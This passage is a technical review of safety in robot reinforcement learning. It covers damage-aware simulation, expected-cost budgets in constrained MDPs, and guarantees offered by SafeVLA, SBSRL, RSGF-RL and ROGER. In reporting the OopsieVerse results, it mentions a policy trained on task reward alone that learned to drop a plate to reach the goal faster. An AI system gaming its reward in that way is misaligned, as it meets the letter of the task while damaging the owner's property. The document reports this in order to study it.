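The simulator assigned the degradation at random, so the robot's own actions never caused it, and the policy maximised expected return with no limit on wear. Shifting work away from a weak joint could therefore wear out the others faster. If two joints share a load equally and one drops to 70% of its former share, the other must carry 130% of its own. If damage is proportional to the cube of the load, the healthy joint wears about 2.2 times as fast.

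## Breakage in household manipulation

A robot in a home can also damage the things it handles. Most simulators don't model this, so dropping a plate onto the counter completes the task as well as setting it down gently. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds damage to two simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. Each object, and the robot itself, has a health value that starts at 100 and falls towards 0 as it takes damage. The paper also supplies 32 household tasks, most of which have a quick solution that risks damage and a more careful one that doesn't.

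### How an object loses health

An object consists of one or more rigid parts, such as the frame and drawers of a cabinet. At each time step, the program takes the contact forces on a part and splits each into a component along the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it. It then adds up the magnitudes to get F∥ and F⊥. F∥ is large when something knocks the part into motion, and F⊥ is large when something squeezes or presses it without moving it. The load ε and the damage d at that step are

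$$\varepsilon=\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp,\qquad d=\Lambda\,\max(\varepsilon-E,\,0).$$

E is the load the part can withstand without damage, Λ is the damage per unit of load above E, and α and β set how sensitive the part is to knocks and squeezing, respectively.

If a gripper squeezes a wineglass with 20 newtons from each side, the two forces cancel and the glass stays still, but their magnitudes add up to 40. With β = 0.5, the load is half of that, or 20, which is 5 above the glass's threshold of 15. Multiplying that excess by the glass's Λ of 100 gives 500 points of damage in a single step, five times its full health.

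| Object | Threshold E | Damage per unit above E | Load that takes all 100 points in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 15 | 100 | 16 |
| Plate | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Laptop | 80 | 100 | 81 |
| Coffee cup | 150 | 1 | 250 |
| Robot | 70 | 0.2 | 570 |

The wineglass is either intact or broken, except at loads between 15 and 16. The robot wears down more gradually, losing one point per step at a load of 75. Its α is only 0.01, so a 1,000-newton knock that sets the arm moving counts as a load of 10 and does no damage. Loads below the threshold never do damage, however often they recur, so the model covers breakage but not the fatigue that Miner's rule adds up.

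An object's health is the lowest health among its parts, so a cabinet with a sound frame and one torn-off drawer has a health of 0. Averaging would make an object with many parts look almost unharmed after one part broke. The minimum can also hide damage. If one drawer is at 40 and another drops from 100 to 60, the cabinet's health stays at 40.

Heat and liquid cause damage in the same way, but only in OmniGibson, which tracks both. The robot loses one point per step for each degree above 40, so at 50 degrees it lasts ten steps. A laptop tolerates contact with 20 simulated particles of liquid and loses 5 points per step for each further particle, so 40 particles ruin it in one step. The program adds up the three kinds of damage. Balaji and colleagues call their formulas approximations, and users have to set the parameters for each new object.

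### What a damage budget of 20 allows

An appendix to the paper restates the problem as a CMDP with a damage budget ĉ. It defines ĉ as "the maximum allowable cumulative health loss an agent or any object may incur" over an episode. The constraint that follows is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\hat c,\qquad C(s_t,a_t)=\sum_k d_k(t),$$

where d_k is the damage of kind k. The sentence that introduces the formula does mention expected damage, so the appendix contains both readings. If h_e is the health of object e at the end of the episode, the definition in words would instead be

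$$P\big(\max_e\,(100-h_e)\le\hat c\big)=1 .$$

With ĉ = 20, no discounting and a single object, the robot could take 20 points off the object in every run, or destroy it in one run out of five and leave it untouched in the other four. Both patterns have a mean cost of 20, just as the Safety Gym policies shared a mean of 25. The formula therefore allows a robot that does one run a day to destroy about 73 objects a year, although an owner who had read only the definition would expect no object ever to fall below 80 points.

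The formula can be stricter than the definition. In one task, the robot puts a cereal box on a shelf, and the scene contains six objects that can be damaged. If each loses 20 points in every run, the policy satisfies the definition, but the total damage per run is 120 points, six times what the formula allows.

Discounting widens the gap, as it did for late falls. With γ = 0.99, which Balaji and colleagues use in two of their learning experiments, a robot could destroy an object after step 160 in every run and still stay within the budget.

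The state in this CMDP already includes the health of every object, so a stricter constraint would not need a larger state. The policy has the record of past damage that the gripper in the two-action example lacked, and that Sauté RL supplies by adding the remaining budget to the state. If no object's health may fall below 80, the damage each object can still take is its current health minus 80.

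### Many scratches for one breakage

The sum over objects is implicit in the formula, but the appendix calls C the total damage signal. Five objects that lose 20 points each therefore count the same as one destroyed object, which loses 100. With a budget of 20, a policy that scuffs five sturdy objects by 5 points each in every run exceeds the budget, averaging 25, while a policy that ruins a laptop in one run out of six stays within it, averaging about 17.

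The common scale has a similar effect, because an egg and the robot both have 100 points to lose. Weighting damage by each object's price would help, but many scratches could still count as much as one breakage. A CMDP can instead give each object its own budget, or add a separate cost of 1 for any run in which something breaks. The second option limits the probability of a breakage, as a cost of 1 per fall limits the probability of falling.

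The number of breakages a budget permits also depends on whether damage still counts after an object's health reaches zero. Balaji and colleagues define health on a scale from 100 to 0, but their update rule can take it below zero, and the appendix defines cost as damage rather than health lost. Taken literally, these rules assign a cost of 100 · (65 − 15) = 5,000 points to knocking a wineglass with a force of 65 newtons for one step. Breaking fifty glasses with 16 newtons each would have the same total cost, although a glass is equally useless after either knock. A budget of 20 would allow the harder knock once in 250 runs or the gentler one once in five.

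If the cost stops at 100 instead, a broken glass adds nothing more, so the robot has no reason to avoid pushing through the pieces. I think the cap is still the better choice because it ties the cost to what the owner loses, but it works best if the episode also ends at the first breakage. Balaji and colleagues do this in one experiment, ending the run with a large penalty when any object's health reaches zero.

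### Completing a task and completing it safely

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, without further training. Such models are robot policies, built on pretrained image and text models, that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team counted a run as safe only if the robot completed the task without any damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
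|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% | 33.6 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% | 50.7 |
| Turn on microwave | 92% | 12% | 41.5 |
| Move item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29.3 |

Across all eight tasks, GR00T completed 60% of runs, but it completed only 11% of runs safely. Another model, pi0, completed 17.5% of runs on the four RoboCasa tasks, none of them safely. The paper reports 30 episodes per task, but GR00T's per-task percentages are all multiples of 4, which fits 25 episodes and not 30. With so few runs, differences between individual tasks are uncertain, but the gap between completion and safe completion is too large and consistent to be chance.

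In the last row of the table, every completed run was safe and kept a health of 100 throughout, but only a fifth of all runs were completed. Since health averaged 29.3 across all runs, it must have averaged about 12 in the failed ones. Safe completion counts gentle and destructive failures the same, so it needs to be reported alongside a measure of damage in failed runs.

Safe completion does have the advantage over the expected budget in the appendix that it judges each run separately.

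### Learning from damage

None of the learning experiments in the paper uses that budget. The three reinforcement learning experiments subtract a fixed multiple of the damage from the task reward. A policy trained on the task reward alone to put down a plate learned to drop it, because that was the fastest way to bring it closer to the goal, and almost none of its runs were safe. With the damage penalty, over 80% of runs were safe. Further training with the penalty raised safe completion from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water and from 13% to 33% for shelving the cereal box.

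The damage signal also helped policies that learn by copying people. Human operators steered the simulated robot through five tasks, and in half of the demonstrations they could see live health bars. A policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped the countertop in every run, but safely in only 35% of them. Safe completion improved when the team trained only on demonstrations with health bars, or removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95.

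Two of these tasks, shelving and pouring water, also ran on a real Franka arm. Over 20 trials, the policy trained on filtered demonstrations completed 75% and behaved unsafely in 15%, for example by toppling a fragile object or spilling water on a laptop. The policy trained without health feedback completed 70% and behaved unsafely in 75%. The difference in unsafe behavior is 60 percentage points, or an 80% reduction, though Balaji and colleagues describe it as a 60% reduction.

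This is good evidence that the simulated damage reflects something real. The safer policy still behaved unsafely in three of its 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of 3% to 38%. If each of those three trials had destroyed one object, the mean damage would have been 15 points per run, which is within a budget of 20.

### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model under an expected cost budget. They started from SPOC, which had learned household tasks by imitation in simulation, and trained it further in a large set of computer-generated houses. The robot had at most 600 steps to find an object, pick one up, or do both.

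Five kinds of event cost 1 each:

- colliding or getting stuck in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- disturbing fragile items near the one it is handling
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

An event that lasts several steps counts once, at the last step. The costs don't depend on severity, so a bump against a wall counts as much as a fallen knife. Zhang and colleagues chose this for clarity, because severity depends on the setting, and leave severity weights to future work.

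Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a method that trains the same starting model for task success alone. FLaRe's cost on the search task levelled off at 11.6, so the budget was about 2.3 unsafe events per run. They say that this common practice avoids arbitrary absolute values. But it also ties the budget to how unsafe the comparison policy is, so if FLaRe had caused twice as many unsafe events, the budget would have allowed twice as many too.

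Zhang and colleagues trained with a Lagrangian method. Their problem statement sets a separate limit for each kind of event, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the method that way. In the implementation details, however, they add all the costs together and apply a single weight and limit to the total. This allows more of one kind of damage in exchange for less of another, as the total in OopsieVerse does.

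The policy's mean cost on the search task was 1.85, compared with 12.36 for FLaRe. It was 0.37 compared with 7.08 for picking up, and 8.08 compared with 43.36 for the combined task. Success rates rose slightly on all three. The reported 83.58% reduction in cost matches the reduction in total cost across the three tasks, most of which comes from the combined task. A second table gives the combined task's cost as 8.98. If the budget for that task was 20% of FLaRe's test cost, or about 8.7, the policy met it according to the first table but exceeded it according to the second.

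A breakdown by type of event shows where the improvement came from:

| Mean cost per run | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spots | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile items | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Precarious objects | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Total | 12.010 | 1.770 |

Total cost fell by 85%, but contact with dangerous equipment more than tripled. Zhang and colleagues write that costs fell in every category, which is true compared with SPOC but not with FLaRe. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from 4 events to 13 over 200 test runs, and a single run with repeated contact could account for much of the rise. The budget would have allowed a far larger one, because corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost. A policy that avoided both completely could have made four times as much contact as FLaRe with stoves, fragile items and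 precarious objects and still met the cost limit of 2.3.

### Worst runs and unfamiliar houses

Unlike many papers on constrained learning, *SafeVLA* reports the spread of costs as well as the mean, with histograms of test runs for the SafeVLA and FLaRe policies. Zhang and colleagues state that no SafeVLA run had a cost above 10 and that its highest cost was 1/35 of FLaRe's. These figures almost certainly exclude the combined task, where the mean cost is above 8. If none of about 200 runs had a cost above 10, the 95% upper bound on the frequency of such runs is roughly 1.5%.

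These results go beyond what the budget guarantees, but they measure only the number of unsafe events in a run, not how much harm those events cause. A run in which the robot knocks a knife off the counter may have a cost of 1 and so rank among the best. Zhang and colleagues list CVaR as future work, but it would have the same limitation if applied to the same event counts.

The policy also remained careful when it failed. On tasks designed to be impossible, its mean cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things. GR00T's failed microwave runs suggest that not every policy is careful when it fails.

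An expected budget also depends on which situations the average includes. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in simplified one-room scenes without the hazards, its mean cost on the search task rose from 1.85 to 5.01. Changing the houses' colours, lighting or materials, separately or together, had a smaller effect, but the mean costs were still between 2.49 and 3.21, above the training budget of 2.3. A robot that meets its budget in the simulator may therefore exceed it in a house that looks different. The team also ran the picking task on a real two-armed robot and reports that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but gives no counts of successes or violations.

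### Later work on vision-language-action models

The objection to averages has since become common. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers SafeVLA, notes that an expected budget does not guarantee safety on individual trajectories. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective, and adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained training but uses a learned video model to predict the costs of future actions.

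Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, compare their method with SafeVLA, which they say leaves "occasional but critical violations". Their method assigns each camera image a safety margin, positive if the situation is safe and negative if it isn't, based on ratings from a separate vision-language model. A neural network, the safety critic, then estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from that point on. The policy learns only from the task reward where this estimate is comfortably positive, and learns only to raise the estimate everywhere else.

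Tayal and Nambi report 57% lower mean cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher across five environments. Their method uses the lowest margin instead of a sum, so a long safe stretch can't dilute one collision. But the critic still averages over random outcomes. Suppose the robot is safe now, and an action leads to a state with a value of +1 in 99% of cases and −1 in the other 1%. The average is 0.98, so the method classes the action as safe, even though it leads to a violation one time in a hundred. The strength of the safety training also still depends on the gap between the mean episode cost and a budget.

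## Safety during training: what two 2026 algorithms guarantee

A policy can meet its budget at the end of training after exceeding it thousands of times. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but they can damage a robot that learns on hardware. Two algorithms from 2026 have guarantees that cover every policy the robot tries while learning. Both guarantees hold "with high probability", but that does not make accidents during training unlikely.

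### Two probabilities

Chance enters training in two places. The data that the robot happens to collect, and the algorithm's own random numbers, determine which policies π₁, π₂, … it tries. Once the robot is following a policy, its starting position, wheel slips and passers-by determine what happens in that episode. A guarantee about what the algorithm learns has the form

$$P_{\text{training}}\big(\mathbb{E}[C\mid\pi_n]\le d\ \text{ for every } n\big)\ \ge\ 0.95 ,$$

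where C is the episode's cost. A guarantee about what happens in an episode has the form P(C > 0 | π) ≤ 0.05.

Suppose that a walking robot trains for 300 episodes with a budget of 0.01 falls per episode, and that the first guarantee applies. If 100 laboratories each trained such a robot, on average at most five of them would ever run a policy that exceeds the budget. In the other 95, policies that used the whole budget would still fall three times on average. The chance of at least one fall in 300 episodes is

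$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\% .$$

The training is therefore safe with a probability of 95%, in the first sense, and also has a 95% chance of including a fall.

Someone deciding before training whether to let the robot train can combine the two numbers. The guarantee fails with probability at most 5%, and the policy may then do anything. If it holds, the chance of a fall in a given episode is at most 1%. The overall chance of a fall is therefore at most 6% per episode, so lowering the budget below 0.01 would help little unless the 5% also came down.

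### Policies that are safe in every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee about what its algorithm, SBSRL, learns. SBSRL chooses policies for a robot whose next state is f*(x, a) plus random noise, where x is the current state, a is the action and f* is an unknown function describing the robot's dynamics. A policy's expected cost depends on f*, so SBSRL can't calculate it.

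SBSRL instead draws M functions from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, centred on a prior model such as a simulator. Each function describes a robot that might be the real one. In one the car slides a little further when it brakes, and in another it turns a little less sharply. If M is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the functions is within a small distance ζ of f* everywhere. SBSRL runs only policies that satisfy

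$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\ \le\ d-\Delta_\zeta\qquad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M,$$

where J_c(π, f) is the expected episode cost of policy π under dynamics f. A policy that meets the tightened budget in every model also meets it in the one that resembles the real robot, and the margin Δ_ζ covers the remaining difference.

After each episode, the algorithm uses the new data to calculate a confidence range for f* and clips every sampled function to that range. The ranges can also be wrong, with probability at most δ. Adding the two error probabilities gives the theorem's guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the robot runs, as well as the final policy, has a true expected cost of at most d.

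In an appendix, Vignola and colleagues state that this limits the expected accumulated cost and does not guarantee that each trajectory costs at most d. They add that nobody can observe an expected cost directly, since that would take infinitely many trajectories. In their experiments, they estimate it by running each policy several more times and averaging the costs.

The theorem requires the designer to know a bound on the prior model's error. It also requires that at least one policy stay within budget, with some margin, under every dynamics function the bound allows. Vignola and colleagues argue that the problem is ill-posed without such prior knowledge, because an algorithm with no information about a robot can't certify any first move as safe.

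A robot that only repeated its first safe policy would learn little. SBSRL therefore also requires each policy to pass through states where the model is still uncertain, unless the most rewarding policy already does so. Exploration ends when no safe policy visits states where the model is uncertain enough. The final policy is then close to the best one that the algorithm could reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe policies. If a robot's slow walk and its run are both safe but every gait in between makes it fall, the algorithm may never find the run.

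The margin in the theorem is

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where d_x is the number of state variables, T the episode length, C_max the highest cost of a step and σ_w the size of the noise. With ten state variables, 1,000 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.01, a margin of one unsafe step requires ζ to be about 0.000000003. The number of samples grows quickly as well. If the bound on the prior model's error is 2 in the theorem's units and δ is 0.025, the formula asks for at least 1.8 billion functions, even without the term that accounts for a small ζ. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice.

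Over five seeds, the Gaussian-process version of SBSRL stayed within budget at every iteration on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that checked the budget only in the average model exceeded it on both tasks.

They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind a tyre obstacle. Its controller acted 60 times a second, despite delays in steering and motion capture. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, which distinguishes a hard crash from a light touch better than counting time steps in contact. SBSRL started from a dataset of earlier real drives and earned more reward than the initial policy, and the team reports that it maintained safety at all times. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

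The theorem doesn't apply to the car, because the team replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The plotted costs are averages over three seeds, so they can't show whether any single drive ended in a crash. Vignola and colleagues leave to future work limits that apply at each state and learning without someone having to put the car back after each episode.

### An update that keeps the policy near the budget

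Robust safe gradient flow-based reinforcement learning (RSGF-RL) needs no model of the robot. A team at Caltech extended the algorithm in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Let θ be the weights of the policy network. V₀(θ) is the negative of the expected reward, so lower is better, and V₁(θ) is the expected cost minus the budget. The policy meets the budget when V₁(θ) ≤ 0.

Ordinary gradient descent would change θ in the direction −∇V₀, which improves the reward fastest. RSGF-RL looks for the direction ξ closest to it that satisfies

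$$\alpha v+g\cdot\xi+\tfrac12\beta\,|\xi|^2\ \le\ 0 ,$$

where v is the current value of V₁ and g is its gradient. It then moves θ a step of size h in that direction. The first term measures how far the policy is from the budget, and the second how quickly the step would raise the cost. The third leaves room for the cost to curve upwards along the way. The positive constants α and β control how cautious the update is.

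In an example with a single weight, suppose α = β = 1, the reward favours a direction of +1, and the cost rises at the same rate as the weight.

| V₁ before the update | Direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (far below budget) | +1 | full step towards more reward |
| −0.2 | +0.18 | small step towards more reward |
| 0 (at the budget) | 0 | no change |
| 0.2 (over budget) | −0.23 | step back towards safety |

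After a violation, RSGF-RL changes direction at the next update, whereas a Lagrangian method raises the weight on cost and may need many updates before the weight is high enough.

If the algorithm knew V₁ and its gradient exactly, a policy that started within budget would stay there, provided the steps were small enough. In reality it has to estimate both from a limited number of runs. If every step has the same size h, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ the policies in the first K updates satisfy

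$$v_t\ \le\ \bar c+(1-\alpha h)^t\,(v_0-\bar c),$$

where v_t is the value of V₁ after t updates and δ̄ is the chance that the estimates at one update are badly off. A policy that starts within budget can therefore exceed it by at most c̄. If the first policy is over budget, the excess shrinks by a factor of 1 − αh at each update until it is down to about c̄. The constant c̄ depends on the errors in the estimates. More runs reduce the random part of these errors but not the bias, which is the part that would remain even after infinitely many runs. A designer who wants no excess at all can subtract c̄ from the budget in advance.

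The original RSGF-RL could limit only the expected sum of step costs. The Caltech extension can limit the expected value of any bounded function of the whole trajectory, including one that equals 1 − δ if the robot enters an unsafe state and −δ if it never does. The mean of this function is the probability of failure minus δ, so requiring V₁ ≤ 0 limits that probability to at most δ (a chance constraint). If the first policy meets the constraint, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ over the randomness in training, every policy's chance of failing in an episode is at most δ + c̄.

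### How expected unsafe steps limit the chance of failure

In the experiments, the team didn't use the chance constraint because it tended to stall learning. They suspect the signal was too sparse, since it has only one value per episode and doesn't show which steps were unsafe. They used an expected sum instead, with a budget strict enough to imply the chance constraint.

A sum can do this because of Markov's inequality, with a threshold of one step. If U_t is 1 when the robot is in an unsafe state at step t and 0 otherwise, and N is the total number of unsafe steps in the episode, then

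$$P(N\ge 1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[N]=\sum_t P(U_t=1).$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most δ, the probability of failure is also at most δ. For δ = 0.01, the budget is 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, 2,500 times smaller than Safety Gym's budget of 25. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the robot may average one unsafe step in 100,000.

A robot can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the budget, because one failure can last for many steps. A drone that drifts too close to a wall in 1% of flights, and stays there for 300 steps each time, satisfies the chance constraint for δ = 0.01. But it averages three unsafe steps per flight, which is 300 times the budget. With failures of that length, it could meet the budget only by failing in at most one of every 30,000 flights on average. Ending the episode at the first unsafe step would make the two constraints equivalent,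 as it does for falls.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, had already proved the undiscounted result. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if it stays in the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is hard to optimise directly, so they replace it with the average, over all steps, of the probability that the robot is safe at that step. For an episode with steps 0 to T, an average of at least 1 − δ/(T + 1) guarantees (1 − δ)-safety.

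The replacement makes the problem harder to solve. For 99% safety over 1,000 steps, the robot must be in a safe state 99.999% of the time on average. Paternain and colleagues show that such a policy exists if some policy is 99.999% safe over the whole episode. If the best available policy fails in 0.5% of episodes and is unsafe for 300 steps each time, it satisfies the original constraint but not the replacement, because it is unsafe in 0.15% of all steps.

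With discounting, Paternain and colleagues can guarantee safety only up to a chosen time, and the budget has to shrink as that time moves later. The Caltech team's bound has the same weakness. If the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most δ/(T + 1) times the sum of the discount weights, their result is

$$P(N\ge 1)\ \le\ \delta\,\kappa(\gamma),\qquad \kappa(\gamma)=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

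At γ = 1, κ is 1 and the bound on the probability of failure is δ. The humanoid experiments used δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ten-second episodes of 500 steps, which makes κ about 30 and the bound about 3. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. For the drone, with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 115. With γ = 0.999, the humanoid's bound would have been a usable 13%.

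The paper uses a discount factor below 1 because it worked better in practice. According to the paper, a stricter budget would restore the exact guarantee. The budget would have to be divided by 30 for the humanoid and by about 2,300 for the drone.

### A humanoid and a drone trained in simulation

The team trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, then ran them on the real robots without further learning. The humanoid learned three skills, each with its own definition of a safe state.

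| Task | Safe state |
|---|---|
| Walking | base at least 0.67 m high, roll within 20°, pitch within 29°, centre of pressure between the feet |
| Squatting | base at least 0.4 m high |
| Crawling | base and head no more than 0.2 m high |
| Drone flight | at least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena |

These limits restrict posture and distance, so a robot can violate them without causing damage. A humanoid that lifts its head to 0.21 m while crawling violates the constraint but is unlikely to break anything. The drone counts as unsafe as soon as it enters the 0.1 m margin, but its episode ends only if it touches something or leaves the arena.

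On all the humanoid tasks, RSGF-RL had a smaller share of episodes with at least one constraint violation than PPO, averaged over five seeds. In squatting, its share was also smaller than those of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of PPO. It earned more reward than CPO on that task and about as much as the Lagrangian version.

PPO with an extra penalty for unsafe states did about as well as RSGF-RL at squatting when the team chose the right penalty weight. They consider this a weak alternative because the right weight varies by task and a designer doesn't know it in advance. For the drone, increasing the penalties made PPO's training unstable.

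The squatting policy trained for about 590 million steps, or roughly 137 days of simulated time, in 4,096 parallel simulators. The drone policy trained for 790 million steps, or about 91 days of flight. Both trained entirely in simulation, so the bound on violations during training applied only to simulated robots. On hardware, the drone avoided obstacles, including two that approached it, and stayed inside the arena. Without a reported number of hardware runs, the 3/n rule can't be used to bound the failure rate.

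They admit that the experiments don't satisfy some of the theory's assumptions, including those on the number of runs per update and the step size, and that they have no tight bounds on the bias in their estimates. They also tightened the height limit from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during crawling training, while the theory assumes a fixed constraint. They call the guarantees loose compared with the safety they observed.

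The published settings show how loose the bound can be. For squatting, α is 0.00002 and h is 0.5, so the bound on the violation shrinks by only one part in 100,000 per update. Training takes about 6,000 updates, each using 24 steps from every simulator, so 94% of the initial violation could remain at the end. For the drone, α is much larger, at 0.1, and the bound halves every 46 updates.

A small α also magnifies errors in the gradient. The formula for c̄ divides the squared error by a number no larger than 2αβ, which with the squatting settings multiplies it by at least 25,000. An error of 0.01 in the estimated cost gradient would therefore add at least 2.5 to the permitted excess, compared with a budget of about 0.02 discounted unsafe steps.

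The theory also requires far more runs than is practical. The squatting network has at least 164,000 weights. If each component of the gradient estimate stayed between −1 and 1, it would take about 800 million runs per update to keep the random error in the gradient below 0.1 throughout training with 95% confidence. The team used 4,096 short segments of 24 steps and added up costs only to the end of each segment, less than half a second ahead.

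The policies may still be safe. The plotted measurements are evidence that RSGF-RL reduces violations, but the theorem adds little to that evidence at these settings.

### Violations that cancel between episodes

Other guarantees apply only to the average over training. If training runs through K policies, a theorem can bound either of two totals:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d,\,0\big).$$

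Suppose the budget is 25 and the learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 50 and 0. Over 1,000 episodes, the first total is zero because each episode under budget offsets one over budget. The second total counts only the excesses and comes to 12,500. The second total is the better measure of damage, because if a robot scrapes a wall for 50 steps in one episode, standing still in the next doesn't remove the scratches.

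The expected budget averages cost over the episodes that a single policy could produce. Here, the average is over the policies that the robot has used, and half of them have an expected cost of twice the limit.

A simple Lagrangian learner can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that the gripper from the two-action example has a bin of 50 castings and a budget of 25 scratches, and that each casting earns one unit of reward and causes one scratch. With a weight λ on scratches, a casting is worth 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the best policy empties the bin, and if λ is above 1, it takes nothing. Let λ start at 0.9 and change after each episode by 0.01 times the difference between the cost and the budget:

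| Episode | λ | Scratches | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 50 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 50 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0 | −0.25 |

The learner never settles on taking 25 castings. Its *mixture policy*, which picks one of the training policies at random before each run, has an expected cost of 25 and meets the budget. Guarantees for Lagrangian methods often apply only to such a mixture. If an engineer instead installs the policy from the last episode, the gripper will either exceed the budget by 25 scratches in every run or do nothing.

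Paternain and colleagues' convergence theorem for their Lagrangian method doesn't settle this either. It bounds the *dual function*, which is the maximum over policies of reward minus λ times the excess cost. In the gripper example, the dual function is 27.5 at λ = 0.9, only 10% above the true optimum of 25, even though the policy at that λ causes twice the permitted number of scratches.

Theoretical work on learning in an unknown CMDP, such as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), usually measures *regret*, the accumulated shortfall compared with an ideal policy. An algorithm has "no regret" if this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average per episode approaches zero. Budget violations can also average out to zero in this way, even when the total counts only the amounts over budget. If the total excess is at most 25√K after K episodes, it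 can reach 2,500 after 10,000 episodes, an average of only 0.25 per episode. But the whole 2,500 could come from 100 early episodes with an expected cost of 50 each, 25 over budget, which might be enough to ruin the robot.

Vignola and colleagues accordingly list *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) among works whose algorithms ensure safety only at convergence and may violate the constraints while they learn. The theorem by Vignola and colleagues gives a stricter guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every term in the second total is zero.

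Kitamura and colleagues (2025) use "episode-wise safety" to mean that the expected cost of each episode's policy stays within a limit. Low-cost training episodes therefore can't cancel out violations in other episodes, but a policy can still meet the limit when some of its possible runs are disastrous, if the rest keep the average low. "Zero violation" can mean either that no policy's expected cost exceeded the budget d or that the robot never entered an unsafe state. With d = 25, a robot could meet the first definition and still hit something in every episode.

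### ROGER on a physical quadruped

Researchers can count unsafe events directly in real training runs, whatever the theory guarantees. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) trained a 60 kg four-legged Unitree B1 to walk from scratch on hardware in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*. Their method, ROGER, adjusts the weights on speed and on penalties at every time step. The penalties are the robot's roll and pitch angles, each with a threshold of 0.2 radians (about 11°, rounded to 10° in the paper).

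ROGER first uses the last few episodes to estimate each penalty the robot is likely to reach at that point in its stride, with an allowance of three standard deviations. It divides each estimate by its threshold, squares the results and adds them. The sum, capped at 1, is the penalties' weight in the reward. If the estimated roll is half its threshold and the pitch is zero, the penalties get a weight of 25% and speed gets 75%. If both angles reach 71% of their thresholds, speed no longer counts and the robot learns only to stay level.

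Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong claim "near-zero constraint violation" throughout learning. In simulation, they counted one violation in 50,000 time steps, caused by random exploration, and no falls. The robot reached 0.6 m/s, twice its speed with CRPO, a method that, whenever penalties exceed a tolerance, ignores the reward and only reduces the penalties. CRPO had no violations in 25,000 steps, so these counts don't show which method is safer.

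The paper also estimates ROGER's violation probability at about 2 × 10⁻¹² percent, or about one violation in 50 trillion steps. This is inconsistent with its own count of one violation in 50,000 steps (0.002%), which is a billion times as often. The estimate comes from fitting a smooth curve to the recorded angles and calculating how much of it lies beyond the threshold. Such a curve is least reliable in its tails, where there are almost no data.

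The comparison with CRPO also depends on the setup. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite an earlier study in which a quadruped trained with CRPO had about 960 violations per 1,000 episodes. In their own simulation, a quadruped trained with CRPO had none. Their controller produces a smooth, rhythmic gait and explores by varying the network's weights once per episode, not by adding noise to every movement. These two features may account for some of the safety of both methods.

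The physical robot started from a standing posture with all its weights at zero, and each trial lasted 300 episodes, or almost an hour. It towed a 15 kg wheeled frame with slack ropes, a safety mechanism designed not to help it balance. After 50 episodes it walked at 0.1 m/s with roll and pitch below 3°, and after 250 it walked at 0.3 m/s. The angles stayed below the threshold throughout the 300 episodes, and the robot completed all five trials without falling.

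It also learned to walk on gravel, on a lubricated whiteboard and with loads on its back. On a field of steps up to 10 cm high, the first attempts failed, and the team had to start training from a gait in which the robot already trotted on the spot.

ROGER's guarantees depend on conditions that a heavy quadruped taking small steps roughly meets. For example, small changes to the policy must not cause sudden large changes in the robot's motion. A simulated one-legged hopper doesn't meet these conditions. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong report that the hopper satisfied its constraints in expectation but could still fall.

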